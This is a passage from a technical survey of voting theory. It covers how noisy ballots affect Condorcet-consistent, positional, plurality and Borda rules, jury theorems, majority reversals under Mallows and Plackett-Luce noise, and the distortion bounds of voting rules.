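A Condorcet-consistent rule avoids these failures but must have others. For example, under any such rule, voters can sometimes gain by staying home (with at least four candidates) or by misreporting their preferences (with at least three). Noise might make these other failures rare, and Xia (2021), in *Semi-Random Impossibilities of Condorcet Criterion*, asked how rare any rule could make them.

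The answer holds for every voting rule, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Suppose that the uniform distribution is among the mixtures that the adversary can reach. Consider groups of up to B voters, where B is at most √n. Then the worst-case probability that the rule respects the Condorcet criterion and gives no such group a reason to misreport is at most

1 - k · B/√n,

where k is a positive number that doesn't depend on the rule, B or n. The same limit applies to groups that gain by staying at home or by turning their ballots upside down.

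The proof for misreporting with three candidates starts from a narrow cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by no more than √n votes. Suppose the rule elects A. Voters with the ranking B-C-A then switch to C-B-A in equal-sized groups until C beats B. Since C already beats A, C is now the Condorcet winner. If the rule still elects A, it violates the Condorcet criterion. If the winner changed from A at some step, the group that switched at that step gained by misreporting, because its members rank A last. The argument is the same if the rule initially elects B or C.

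At least one of the roughly √n/B steps along the way involves a violation. When the expected profile is close to uniform, narrow cycles of this kind occur with a probability that doesn't vanish as n grows. Xia then shows that the violations can't all fall in unlikely profiles, so the total probability of a violation is at least of order B/√n.

Copeland, minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze already achieve this rate for misreporting by groups of any size up to √n, and for single voters who stay at home. No new rule can improve on them by more than a constant factor. Plurality, Borda and instant-runoff do much worse on the combined test because their chance of violating the Condorcet criterion doesn't vanish.

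Whether a failure rate of 1/√n is low enough depends on the cost of a failure. In Xia's example, a failure forces a new vote, which has a cost proportional to the number of voters. The expected cost then grows as √n, even though the probability of a new vote tends to zero. The constant k may also depend strongly on the number of candidates, so the formula doesn't give the actual risk in an election of a given size.

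## When do nearly all voting rules agree?

When all the ballots are noisy versions of one shared reference ranking, almost every voting rule elects the candidate at the top of that ranking with high probability, as long as the noise affects all candidates in the same way. This can happen when the members of a jury hear the same evidence, or when thousands of online workers judge the same set of images, and their rankings differ mainly because each person makes mistakes. The adversary in smoothed analysis, by contrast, makes plurality miss the Condorcet winner by combining voters who disagree deeply, such as a block that ranks A-B-C and a block that ranks C-B-A.

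### Uniform noise around one ranking

In the Perturbed Culture, each voter casts the reference ranking with probability θ and a random ranking otherwise, so each candidate's expected margin over every candidate below her in the reference ranking is θ. Durand recounts that Williamson and Sargent devised the model to find out how seriously to take majority cycles. Under impartial culture, the probability that there is no Condorcet winner does not vanish as the electorate grows, but in the Perturbed Culture it tends to zero for any θ above zero.

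Most rules that don't use head-to-head contests reach the same result. With m candidates, the top candidate's expected share of first places is θ + (1 - θ)/m and each rival's is (1 - θ)/m, so her lead under plurality is also θ. With five candidates and θ = 0.1, she has 28% and they have 18% each. Among any k candidates that include her, a share θ + (1 - θ)/k of voters rank her highest. This is more than 1/k, so she is a Super Condorcet Winner and instant-runoff elects her. Under Borda, she leads the second candidate by θ points per voter and the others by more.

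Veto is the exception because the reference ballots put only the bottom candidate last, so the other m - 1 candidates tie in expectation. With five candidates, veto elects each of the other four about a quarter of the time, however many people vote.

All of this assumes sincere ballots. With five candidates and θ = 0.1, 45% of voters rank any given rival above the top candidate. If all of them voted for that rival, the rival would win under plurality by 45% to 28%. For each rule, Durand calculated the value of θ below which such a coalition succeeds with high probability and above which it fails. With five candidates, this threshold is 0 for instant-runoff, 1/7 for minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze, 1/5 for Kemeny, 3/13 for plurality, 1/4 for Copeland and 1/2 for Borda. These coalitions may need nearly half the electorate to coordinate perfectly, which would be difficult. Still, rules that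 agree on sincere ballots can differ greatly in how easily voters can overturn the result.

### Mallows noise around one ranking

Under Mallows noise, comparing each ballot with the one obtained by swapping two alternatives gives both the margins and the first-place shares. Caragiannis and colleagues show that if a ballot ranks a above b, as the reference ranking does, swapping the two makes it disagree with the reference on at least one more pair, and on exactly one more if a and b are neighbours in the reference. The new ballot's probability is therefore φ times that of the old ballot for neighbours, and at most φ times otherwise.

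This exchange matches every ballot that ranks a above b with one that ranks b above a. For neighbours, the two groups of ballots have probabilities in the ratio 1 : φ, so a's expected margin over b is

(1 - φ)/(1 + φ).

The margin is larger for candidates further apart. Applying the same exchange to the ballots that rank a first gives all the ballots that rank b first, so first-place shares fall by a factor of φ with each step down the reference ranking.

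With five candidates and φ = 0.8, the noise is fairly heavy, and the expected results are:

| Candidate | First places | A's margin over her | Last places |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29.7% | | 12.2% |
| B | 23.8% | 0.111 | 15.2% |
| C | 19.0% | 0.184 | 19.0% |
| D | 15.2% | 0.255 | 23.8% |
| E | 12.2% | 0.324 | 29.7% |

A wins under plurality and in every head-to-head contest, but plurality needs more voters to pick A reliably. Plurality compares A and B using only the 53.5% of ballots that rank one of them first. On those ballots, A leads B by 1 to 0.8, the same ratio as in their head-to-head contest. By the normal approximation, plurality therefore needs about 1.9 times as many voters as the head-to-head contest to separate A from B with equal confidence.

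Adding candidates hurts plurality only slightly. However many there are, A and B together get at least 1 - φ², or 36%, of the first places, so plurality never needs more than about 2.8 times as many voters as the pairwise count. Adding candidates hurts veto much more, because veto depends on last places and the share of ballots that rank A or B last shrinks exponentially with the number of candidates. That share is 27% with five candidates but only 0.66% with twenty, so with twenty candidates veto needs about 150 times as many voters as the pairwise count.

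The next table uses the normal approximation to show roughly how many ballots are needed to put A ahead of B 99% of the time with five candidates. It includes the Perturbed Culture with θ = 0.1, where A's margin over B is about the same size.

| Count | Perturbed Culture, θ = 0.1 | Mallows noise, φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head contest | 540 | 430 |
| Plurality | 240 | 810 |
| Borda | 2,480 | 550 |
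| Veto | no number is enough | 1,590 |

Plurality does best under uniform noise because 60% of the random ballots rank neither A nor B first and so don't affect the difference between them, whereas every random ballot adds a vote to one side of the head-to-head contest. Borda does badly under uniform noise because a random ballot often puts A and B several places apart, while a reference ballot gives A only one more point than B. Under Mallows noise, wide gaps in the wrong direction are less common, and Borda is almost as efficient as the head-to-head contest. Which rule is most efficient depends on the noise, although every entry but one stops mattering once the electorate is large enough.

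Simulations give similar results. *Approximating Voting Rules from Truncated Ballots* (2020) generated 1,000 Mallows elections for each setting and tested whether ballots cut off after the top few places gave the same winner as full rankings. The winners always matched with seven candidates and at least 500 voters. With 20 candidates and 2,000 voters, they still sometimes differed under very heavy noise (φ = 0.9), as the formulas predict. At that noise level, the margin between neighbours is only 0.053, and with 2,000 voters A beats B head-to-head about 99% of the time but gets more first places only about 86% of the time.

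### Why the agreement is so broad

The exchange argument extends beyond Mallows noise to any model in which swapping two candidates into the reference order always makes a ballot more likely. The top candidate in that order, A, then has a positive expected margin over every rival, so all Condorcet-consistent rules elect A with high probability.

A also appears among the top j candidates on more ballots than B does, for every j up to m - 1. Caragiannis and colleagues say that A position-dominates B when this holds. It holds here because swapping A and B turns the ballots that rank only A in the top j into those that rank only B there, and the ballots with A in the top j are more likely. Every positional scoring rule then elects A, because a candidate's total is a weighted sum of how often she appears in the top one, the top two and so on.

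The argument also works for instant-runoff. Suppose A is still in the running and a ballot ranks another remaining candidate first among those left. Swapping that candidate with A gives a more likely ballot, with A first among them. A therefore has the largest expected share of first-place votes in every possible round, and all nine rules elect her in a large enough electorate.

The Perturbed Culture meets the condition only partly, because all ballots other than the reference ranking are equally likely. Exchanging one of these ballots for another therefore doesn't change the probability, which is why veto produces a tie.

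### Recovering the whole ranking

A rule that easily finds the best candidate may still rank the rest poorly. Caragiannis and colleagues treat each rule as a way of producing a full ranking (Borda, for example, sorts the candidates by their points) and ask how many ballots it needs to recover the entire reference ranking.

They define two families of rules. A pairwise-majority consistent rule returns a ranking whenever the majority in every head-to-head contest agrees with it. Kemeny, Copeland, Schulze and ranked pairs belong to this family. A position-dominance consistent rule returns a ranking whenever each candidate in it position-dominates everyone below her. This family includes all positional scoring rules and Bucklin, which sorts candidates by how far down the ballots one must go before a majority has listed them.

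A rule is accurate in the limit if the probability that it returns the reference ranking approaches one as ballots are added. Both families are accurate in the limit under Mallows noise, and under any noise that makes a ranking less likely the more pairs it reverses relative to the reference ranking.

No rule belongs to both families, because the two definitions can require different answers on the same ballots. The paper proves this with eleven voters:

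| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A-B-C |
| 2 | B-A-C |
| 3 | B-C-A |
| 2 | C-A-B |

A beats both B and C by 6 to 5, and B beats C by 9 to 2, so the pairwise ranking is A-B-C. But B has more first places than A (5 to 4) and more places in the top two (9 to 8), so the positional ranking is B-A-C. This electorate has the same structure as the earlier one in which every points system missed the Condorcet winner. Pairwise and positional rules differ, but they agree under Mallows noise because such patterns are vanishingly rare in large samples.

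The number of ballots required differs greatly between rules. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that pairwise-majority consistent rules can recover the ranking with a probability of error of at most ε using a number of ballots proportional to ln(m/ε), and that no rule can improve on this rate. The smallest expected margin, (1 - φ)/(1 + φ), doesn't depend on the number of candidates, m, so adding candidates only increases the number of pairwise contests that must be decided correctly.

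The Hoeffding exponent in their proof is four times too large, which doesn't affect this growth rate but does affect the actual numbers. With five candidates, φ = 0.8 and a risk of 1%, the printed formula asks for 317 ballots. With that many, the contest between the top two candidates alone goes wrong about 2.3% of the time. If δ is the smallest expected margin, the corrected condition, counting all the pairs, is

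n ≥ (2/δ²) · ln(m(m - 1)/(2ε)),

which gives 1,119.

The Kemeny rule needs the fewest ballots of any rule to recover the whole reference ranking under Mallows noise. Its ranking has the fewest disagreements with the ballots, which makes it the most likely reference ranking given those ballots.

Plurality needs exponentially many ballots to do the same, at least 1/(8φᵐ⁻²). Very few voters put either of the last two candidates first, and until some do, first-place votes give no information about the order of those two. With 50 candidates and φ = 0.8, the corrected formula guarantees that a pairwise-majority consistent rule recovers the whole ranking with 1,898 ballots. By the normal approximation, plurality needs about 55 million to put just the last two candidates in the right order 99% of the time.

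This bound applies only to recovering the whole ranking, so it isn't evidence against using plurality to choose a winner. In the same example with 50 candidates, about 1,200 ballots are enough for plurality to separate the top two with 99% confidence. Caragiannis and colleagues note a similar contrast with Flavio Chierichetti and Jon Kleinberg (2012), who studied voters looking for a single correct alternative and whose results suggest that plurality is not far from optimal. For recovering the whole ranking, Borda falls between the two extremes, needing a number of ballots that grows at most as m² ln(m/ε).

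Real errors may not follow the Mallows model. Caragiannis and colleagues cite experiments by Mao, Procaccia and Chen (2013) in which the noise was far from what the model predicts. They therefore looked for guarantees that need only a measure of distance between rankings and the assumption that rankings closer to the true one are more likely. Both families remain accurate in the limit when distance is the total number of places the candidates have moved, or the largest number of places any one candidate has moved.

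Under other distance measures, plurality can fail to recover the full ranking. Suppose distance is the number of positions where two rankings differ, and the reference is A-B-C. B-A-C and C-B-A each differ from it in two positions, and B-C-A and C-A-B each differ in three. B and C therefore have equal expected shares of first places, so plurality can order them correctly only by chance. Plurality still picks A in a large electorate, because A-B-C is more likely than any other ballot and this gives A the largest expected share of first places.

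In *Modal Ranking*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah looked for a rule that works for every such distance. Within a very large class that contains nearly all the standard rules, they found only one, which returns the ranking that appears on the most ballots. They acknowledge that this rule is sensible only when voters vastly outnumber candidates. With ten candidates and Mallows noise at φ = 0.8, only about one ballot in 51,000 matches the reference ranking exactly, so the most common ranking among a few thousand ballots would be mostly due to chance.

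### The plurality jury theorem

Plurality can also be analysed without a model of full rankings. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) assumes that one of k options is correct and that each voter independently votes for option i with probability pᵢ. If pᵢ is higher for the correct option than for any other, the correct option is the most likely to win under plurality, whatever the number of voters, and its probability of winning tends to one as the electorate grows.

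Another exchange argument proves the first part. For any set of vote totals in which a wrong option wins, swapping that option's total with the correct option's gives a more likely result. The second part follows from the law of large numbers.

The theorem can hold even when voters are right less than half the time. With five options, for instance, a voter who chooses the correct one with probability 0.21 can still contribute to a reliable result, provided that no other option is as likely. This answers a common objection to jury theorems, that voters facing many options are unlikely to be right more than half the time.

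A small advantage does need a large electorate, however. List and Goodin calculated the probability that the correct option wins outright:

| Probability of voting for each option, correct one first | 11 voters | 51 voters | 301 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.512 | 0.770 | 0.980 | about 1 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.410 | 0.605 | 0.834 | 0.965 |
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.268 | 0.338 | 0.407 | 0.489 |

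In the last row, it takes about 36,000 voters to reduce each rival's chance of overtaking the correct option to 1%. That fits the paper's remark that city-sized electorates are enough even in bad cases.

They then compared plurality with rules that require full rankings. To generate the rankings, they imagined an urn with balls for each option in proportion to its probability. The first ball drawn gives a voter's first choice. After all balls for that option are removed, the next draw gives her second choice. With 51 voters and three options with probabilities 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, the correct option wins 67% of the time under plurality, 74% under pairwise comparison and instant-runoff, and about 76% under Borda and Coombs, a rule that repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the most last places.

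List and Goodin conclude that the common rules are almost equally good at finding the truth, so a society can choose among them on other grounds, such as simplicity or fairness. Their numbers support this for electorates like the ones they simulated, but much of the agreement follows from the urn model they used. This is the Plackett-Luce model with the same strengths for every voter. If one option is more likely than another to come first, it is also more likely to come second once the first choice is removed, and it beats the other option head-to-head. For example, if the correct option comes first with probability 0.40 and a rival with probability 0.30, a voter ranks the correct option above that rival with probability 0.40/0.70, or 57%. The exchange argument therefore applies, and all the rules they compared must converge on the same winner as the electorate grows. Their comparison measures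 how fast the rules converge, not how often they would disagree if the noise were different. List and Goodin themselves present the urn as only one of many possible methods.

Given a set of ballots, the option most likely to be correct is the pairwise winner if voters are nearly always right about each pair, and the Borda winner if they are barely better than chance. This result is due to Condorcet and was formalised by Peyton Young. The two winners can differ when there are few ballots, but under Mallows noise they coincide with high probability as the electorate grows.

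### When the noise differs between candidates

The plurality theorem requires the best candidate to have the largest expected share of first places. Having the highest value, or beating every rival head-to-head, doesn't guarantee that. The 2025 paper *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* states that, with independent voters, if some wrong option has a larger expected share than the correct one, the probability that plurality elects the correct one tends to zero as the electorate grows.

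This can happen even when the candidates have a single shared ordering by value and there are no opposing blocs, if the errors are larger for some candidates than for others. Suppose W is worth exactly 0.1 to every voter. B and C are each worth 0 on average, but each voter's value for each of them includes an independent error from a standard normal distribution. W might be a familiar incumbent whom everyone judges alike, and B and C newcomers about whom opinions vary widely.

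A voter ranks W above B if her value for B is below 0.1, which has probability 0.54. The same is true of C. W therefore beats both by 54 to 46, an expected margin of 0.08. But W comes first only if both B and C are below 0.1, and the probability of that is 0.54², or 29%. The expected shares of the rankings are:

| Rankings | Share of each |
|---|---|
| W-B-C and W-C-B | 14.6% |
| B-W-C and C-W-B | 24.8% |
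| B-C-W and C-B-W | 10.6% |

B and C each have 35.4% of the first-place votes. With 5,000 voters, W is the ballot Condorcet winner with probability above 99.9999% but wins under plurality with probability below 0.01%. Instant-runoff almost certainly eliminates W in the first round, then elects B or C with about equal probability. Borda elects W, who averages 1.08 points per voter, compared with 0.96 each for B and C. Veto also elects W, because only 21% of voters rank W last.

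The exchange argument fails here because moving W, the better candidate, above B makes the ballot less likely. B-W-C has a share of 24.8%, while W-B-C has only 14.6%. W's value varies less from voter to voter than the others' do, so W usually ranks in the middle, while the others often come first and often come last. If W's value had a random error of the same size as the others', W would also have the most first places.

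Adding more rivals of the same kind makes plurality's error worse. With five rivals, W still beats each one by 54 to 46 but gets only 4.6% of first-place votes, against about 19% for each rival. Borda still elects W, because the rivals tie with one another in expectation and their scores differ from W's only because W beats each of them.

W has the highest average value, 0.1 against 0, so this failure can't be defended by saying that plurality chose the candidate with the greater total value. Pivato (2014) proves that, under certain plausible random models of people's values, any Condorcet-consistent rule selects the candidate with the highest total value in a large population with very high probability. The pairwise rules also select that candidate here.

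In a large electorate, W beats both rivals head-to-head exactly when W's value is above 0, and Borda elects W in the same cases. Plurality elects W only when the value is above about 0.195, so it fails to elect the Condorcet winner at values between 0 and 0.195. Veto elects W at any value above about -0.195, including values at which W loses to both rivals.

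## Can noise change which candidate the majority appears to prefer?

When every ballot is a noisy copy of one shared ranking, the leading candidate usually stays ahead. In a contested election, voters' true preferences differ. If one candidate's supporters make more errors than another's, the candidate most voters prefer can have a minority of the expected vote, and adding voters then makes the wrong result more likely.

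### When one side makes more errors

Take two candidates, a and b, and let eᵢ be the probability that voter i's ballot reverses her true order of the two. If she prefers a, she adds +1 to the margin with probability 1 - eᵢ and -1 with probability eᵢ, which averages 1 - 2eᵢ. If she prefers b, she adds -(1 - 2eᵢ) on average. Let sᵢ be +1 for a voter who prefers a and -1 for one who prefers b. The expected pairwise margin over n voters is then

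μ(a,b) = (1/n) · Σ sᵢ(1 - 2eᵢ).

On average, noise multiplies voter i's contribution to the majority margin between a pair of candidates by 1 - 2eᵢ. This factor is 1 if she never gets the pair wrong, 0 if she gets it wrong half the time, and negative if she gets it wrong more often than right.

Uniform noise multiplies every voter's expected contribution to a pairwise margin by the same factor, 1 - q, so no expected margin changes sign. The signs also stay the same when some pairs are harder to judge than others, provided that all voters have the same error rate on any given pair. The margins then shrink by different factors, so a rule that compares their sizes, such as Borda, may elect a different candidate.

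A reversal requires the two sides to keep different parts of their votes. Suppose 55% of voters favour X and keep 0.2 (an error rate of 40%), while 45% favour Y and keep 0.5 (an error rate of 25%). Then

μ(X,Y) = 0.55 × 0.2 - 0.45 × 0.5 = -0.115.

X has a true margin of 0.10 over Y, but Y has an expected lead of 0.115 in the noisy votes. With 1,000 voters, Hoeffding's inequality gives X at most a 0.14% chance of tying or beating Y.

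The expected margin equals the true margin times the average part that voters keep, plus the covariance between sᵢ and the part that voter i keeps. In this example the first term is 0.034 and the covariance is -0.149, so the expected margin is -0.115. If careless voters are equally common on both sides, the covariance is zero and the true majority stays ahead.

Rare errors also don't reverse large majorities. If no voter's error rate on a pair exceeds e, the worst case for a is that all of her supporters err at rate e and b's supporters never err. Even then, a leads in expectation if her true margin exceeds e/(1 - e). Error rates of up to 10% can therefore reverse a margin of at most about 0.11, and error rates of up to 2% a margin of at most about 0.02.

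### Mallows noise around each voter's own ranking

Under Mallows noise the two sides can have different error rates even if nobody is more careless than anyone else. A ballot is less likely to reverse two candidates who are far apart in the voter's true ranking. Mao and Wu (2020), in *Learning Mixtures of Permutations*, quote the formula that Mallows derived. If one candidate is first and the other k-th in the stretch of the ranking that runs from one to the other, so that k = 2 for neighbours, the ballot keeps their order with probability

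k/(1 - φᵏ) - (k - 1)/(1 - φᵏ⁻¹).

At φ = 0.5 this is 67% for neighbours, 76% with one candidate in between and 89% with three in between.

Now suppose that 55% of voters have the true ranking X-Y-Z and 45% have Y-Z-X. X beats both rivals by 0.10 and is the true Condorcet winner. At φ = 0.5, X's supporters keep only 0.333 of their votes in the contest between X and Y, because they rank the two next to each other. Y's supporters have Z in between and keep 0.524. The expected margin is

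μ(X,Y) = 0.55 × 0.333 - 0.45 × 0.524 = -0.052.

Y also beats Z, by 0.33, so Y is the expected Condorcet winner and every Condorcet-consistent rule converges on Y. By the normal approximation, X beats Y on the ballots 30% of the time with 101 voters, 5% of the time with 1,001, and less than one time in a million with 10,001. Z's presence determines who wins this election, although Z has no chance of winning because every voter prefers Y to Z.

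X's expected lead over Y shrinks to zero at φ = 0.127, and above that Y is expected to lead. The next table gives the share of voters X needs to stay ahead of Y when X's supporters rank Y second and Y's supporters rank Y first and X last.

| Noise level | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 0.1 | 54.1% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| φ = 0.5 | 61.1% | 70.3% | 74.7% |
| φ = 0.8 | 62.3% | 74.4% | 84.7% |
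| φ close to 1 | 62.5% | 75.0% | 86.4% |

With any number of candidates, Mallows noise cannot reverse a true margin greater than φ in a large electorate. For any pair of candidates, each voter's expected contribution to the margin under noise is between (1 - φ)/(1 + φ) and 1 times its true value. The lower bound applies when the voter ranks the two candidates next to each other.

The direction of the distortion is also predictable. With three candidates, a little algebra turns the expected margin into

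μ(a,b) = (1 - φ)/(1 + φ) · [m(a,b) + w·d],

where w = 2φ/(1 + φ + φ²) and d is the share of voters who rank a first and b last minus the share who rank b first and a last. If w were 1, the bracket would be a's lead over b in Borda points per voter. In fact w rises from 0 without noise to 2/3 as φ approaches 1, so noise moves each head-to-head contest part of the way towards the Borda result. With more candidates and heavy noise, the expected margin becomes proportional to twice the Borda lead plus the true margin. In the example, Borda prefers Y to X by 1.45 points to 1.10 before there is any noise at all.

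### Predicted ballots and the Borda rule

Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, studied a system in which each ballot is a guess about the voter's ranking. Software learns each person's preferences from sample choices, predicts how she would rank the options in a new decision, and applies a voting rule to the predictions. The researchers were building such a system for a non-profit that decides which organisation receives each food donation. Donors, recipients, volunteers and employees each compared about 100 pairs of possible recipients, and the software learned to predict such choices with about 90% accuracy.

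They asked which voting rules give the same result on the predicted rankings as on the true ones. They modelled each prediction as Mallows noise around that voter's own ranking, which suits software trained and tested on pairwise comparisons. The difficulty was converting 90% accuracy into a value of φ. If the software were 90% accurate on recipients adjacent in a voter's ranking, φ would be 0.11 and it would almost never misorder two recipients 30 places apart, which they considered too optimistic. They therefore assumed that the measured accuracy applies to comparisons between a voter's first choice and her κ-th, without fixing κ. With κ = 10, 90% accuracy corresponds to φ of about 0.71.

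Their positive theorem concerns Borda. If one candidate's average true Borda score exceeds another's by a large enough gap, the probability that the predicted ballots fail to preserve the two candidates' order falls exponentially with the number of voters. The required gap is of the order of κ log κ points per voter, regardless of the number of voters or candidates. The proof starts from the fact that noise moves a candidate s or more places in a given direction on one ballot with probability at most φˢ/(1 - φ). Moving her average position by s over n ballots takes a total of ns places, and the proof adds up the probabilities of all the ways to divide that total among the voters.

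Their inequality has conservative constants. At φ = 0.5, it gives no guarantee until the Borda gap is about 13 points per voter, which is impossible with fewer than 14 candidates. For large electorates, a simpler argument covers smaller gaps. Mallows noise shifts a candidate's expected position on a ballot by less than φ/(1 - φ) places, so it can't reverse a Borda gap of more than 2φ/(1 - φ) points per voter, which is two points at φ = 0.5.

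Their negative theorem covers the pairwise-majority consistent rules, such as Kemeny and Copeland. For every φ between 0 and 1 and any number of candidates from three upwards, they construct an electorate with these properties:

- The true majorities form a clear ranking, and each margin is a fixed share of the electorate.
- In a large electorate, the predicted ballots almost certainly form a clear ranking too, but a different one.

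In the construction from the table above, a share α of voters rank X first, and the rest have the same order except that X comes last. The value of α is midway between one half and the share that X needs to beat the next candidate under noise. For three candidates and φ = 0.5, this makes α 55.6%. Hoeffding's inequality then shows that, with high probability, the noisy votes preserve the majority order of the other candidates, and X loses to the next candidate without ending up in a cycle.

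They also simulated elections with 100 voters and 40 candidates. They drew the true rankings from Mallows noise around one ranking, or around that ranking for some voters and its reverse for others, and then added a second round of noise to each voter's ranking to get the predictions. In the elections built around one ranking, the second round of noise never reversed a pair in the Borda order for φ up to 0.3. At φ = 0.4 it reversed even the closest pairs less than 1% of the time, but at φ = 0.9 it reversed nearly tied pairs almost half the time. In every setting, reversals became much rarer as the true Borda gap grew. The simulations measured only Borda's stability and did not include any pairwise rule for comparison.

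Kahng and colleagues conclude that Borda is especially attractive for virtual democracy, and they use it in their system. This follows if the aim is to reproduce the Borda result that the true rankings would have given, but not if the aim is to elect the true Condorcet winner. With 55% X-Y-Z and 45% Y-Z-X, the Condorcet winner is X, but Borda elects Y at every noise level, including none. The pairwise rules elect X until φ reaches 0.127 and Y after that, so they are less stable but right more often. Kahng and colleagues note that the two theorems aren't directly comparable, because a large Borda gap is not the same as a large majority.

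In some electorates, Mallows noise makes Borda elect the wrong candidate while pairwise rules still elect the Condorcet winner. Suppose there are ten candidates, 55% of voters rank X first and Y second, and 45% rank Y fifth and X sixth, with the other candidates spread evenly over the remaining places. X is both the true Condorcet winner and the true Borda winner, leading Y by 0.10 points per voter. X and Y are neighbours in every true ranking, so the noise shrinks X's pairwise margin over Y without reversing it, and the pairwise rules continue to elect X. But a candidate at the top of a ranking can only fall, so noise shrinks the expected gap in points between neighbours more there than in the middle. At φ = 0.5, the gap falls from 1 to 0.66 at the top and to 0.87 in the middle. Y then leads X by 0.028 Borda points per voter, and with a million voters, Borda elects Y with probability above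 99%.

### Errors that depend on the strength of preference

Mallows noise depends on the number of places between two candidates. In the Plackett-Luce model it depends on how much more the voter values one than the other. By the formula given earlier for that model, the part of her vote that a voter with a utility gap of g keeps is

(1 - e^(-βg)) / (1 + e^(-βg)).

Suppose 55% of voters prefer X by 1 unit and 45% prefer Y by 3 units.

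| β | X's supporters keep | Y's supporters keep | Expected margin of X over Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.093 |
| 3 | 0.905 | 1.000 | 0.048 |
| 2 | 0.762 | 0.995 | -0.029 |
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.905 | -0.153 |
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.149 | -0.040 |

Y takes the lead when β falls below about 2.3. When noise is heavy, each voter's expected contribution to the margin is close to βg/2, which is proportional to the strength of her preference. The expected margin is close to β/2 times the average utility difference, which here is 0.55 × 1 - 0.45 × 3 = -0.80. Under heavy noise, the candidate with the higher total utility is therefore expected to win the majority vote, although every ballot still counts once.

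This applies to every pairwise contest, so heavy noise can even remove a majority cycle. Suppose three equal groups value A, B and C at (1, 0.5, 0), (0, 1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0, 1). Under their true preferences, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. At β = 5, A is the expected Condorcet winner, with margins of 0.28 over B and 0.17 over C. A also has the highest total utility.

Someone who wants the candidate with the greatest total utility may welcome this kind of noise, but the case for it assumes that a unit of utility reduces everyone's errors equally. Pivato (2013), in *Statistical utilitarianism*, objects that earlier election models turn every voter's utilities into voting probabilities in the same way, and so implicitly assume a particular method of comparing utility between people. In such a model, a voter who cares a great deal but finds the ballot paper confusing appears to have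 only a weak preference.

### When the majority and the total agree

Pivato (2014), in *Condorcet Meets Bentham*, tests whether the candidate preferred by the true majority also has the higher total utility, using each voter's utility for a minus her utility for b. A majority prefers a if the median of these differences is positive, and a has the higher total if their mean is positive. In the example above, the median is +1 for X and the mean is -0.80, so the majority prefers X but the other candidate has the higher total. The majority and the total always agree if the mean is more than one standard deviation from zero, because the median is never more than one standard deviation from the mean.

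If the median and mean utility differences have the same sign for every pair of candidates, there is a true Condorcet winner, and that candidate has the highest total utility. Pivato proves that this happens with high probability in a large population when voters draw their utilities independently from a suitable distribution. Any multivariate normal distribution is suitable if the candidates' means differ. If there are seven candidates, 40% of voters are on the losing side of the closest contest, and the variance of every difference is at most ten times its squared mean, the chance of a disagreement between median and mean among 10,000 voters is at most about 2.5%. A similar result holds for voters who prefer whatever is closest to their ideal policy, if the ideal policies are spread evenly enough around a centre.

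Noise can reverse the majority's apparent preference even when the median and mean preferences both favour the majority's candidate. Suppose 52% of voters prefer X by 0.1, 40% prefer Y by 1 and 8% prefer X by 10. The median and the mean both favour X, and X leads in expectation at β = 100 and at β = 0.1. At β = 2, however, Y leads in expectation by 0.17, because noise greatly reduces X's expected margin among the 52%, whose preference is weak, but reduces Y's margin among the 40% much less.

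If the utility differences are spread symmetrically around their mean, no reversal can occur at any β. Each voter who deviates from the mean in one direction has a counterpart who deviates equally in the other, and together the two always favour the candidate the mean favours. Normal distributions are symmetric, so in Pivato's normal model the true Condorcet winner, the expected Condorcet winner and the candidate with the highest total utility are almost certainly the same person in a large electorate.

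The problem comes from reducing utilities to rankings. In Pivato's earlier paper, voters report numerical utilities with errors that average zero, so the errors cancel in the sum. In one example, 600,000 voters are enough to give a 99% probability of choosing a candidate whose utility is within about 1% of the utility scale from the best candidate's, even when the scales that different voters use are uncertain. If the same errors occur before each voter turns her utilities into a ranking, they no longer cancel, because an error matters only when it is large enough to change the order.

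### How much utility the winner can lose

A lukewarm majority can still defeat an intense minority when noise is light. Alipour and Goyal calculate how much this can cost when utilities lie between 0 and 1 and voters follow the Plackett-Luce model. They measure a rule by its distortion: the highest total utility of any candidate divided by the winner's total, in the worst possible electorate, as the number of voters grows without limit. With two candidates, the distortion of majority rule is at most

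(β/2) · (1 + e^(-β)) / (1 - e^(-β)).

This bound comes from *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), which compares voting rules with methods for training AI systems on people's judgements. The bound rises from 1.08 at β = 1 to 2.53 at β = 5 and 5.00 at β = 10, so the worst case gets worse as β rises and noise falls. For example, a minority might gain a full unit from Y while everyone else gains a tiny amount from X. If β is high, most of X's supporters will still vote for X, so X can win with a small total. With more noise, X's supporters must gain more before they can outvote the minority.

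An expected Condorcet winner either has the highest total or wins head-to-head against the candidate who does. The two-candidate bound therefore applies to every Condorcet-consistent rule whenever an expected Condorcet winner exists. At β = 5, her total is at least 39% of the highest.

If the expected margins form a cycle, Copeland's winner may have lost to the best candidate but beaten a third candidate who beat the best one. Alipour and Goyal prove that Copeland's distortion is then at most twice the two-candidate bound, or 5.07 at β = 5, and that Borda has the same limit. This limit doesn't depend on the number of candidates.

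Plurality does much worse. In an example with 20 candidates and β = 5, 6% of voters assign utility 1 to W and 0 to everyone else, while the other 94% assign 0 to W and 1 to everyone else. W gets 5.4% of the first places and each of the others gets 5.0%, because they split the remaining votes equally. In a large electorate, plurality therefore elects W, even though W's total utility is less than a fifteenth of any rival's and W loses every head-to-head contest by a wide margin.

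Without noise, the usual theory ranks the rules in the opposite order. If each voter's utilities add up to one, plurality's worst-case distortion grows as m² with m candidates, the best possible rate for a rule that doesn't use chance, while the distortion of Copeland and Borda is unbounded. The reversal under noise supports the common view that plurality is the weaker rule, but distortion is an awkward measure. Alipour and Goyal point out that voters in the model respond to differences in utility, while distortion is a ratio. Adding the same amount to every utility would reduce the ratio without changing any ballots.

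### Can a rule that knows the noise undo it?

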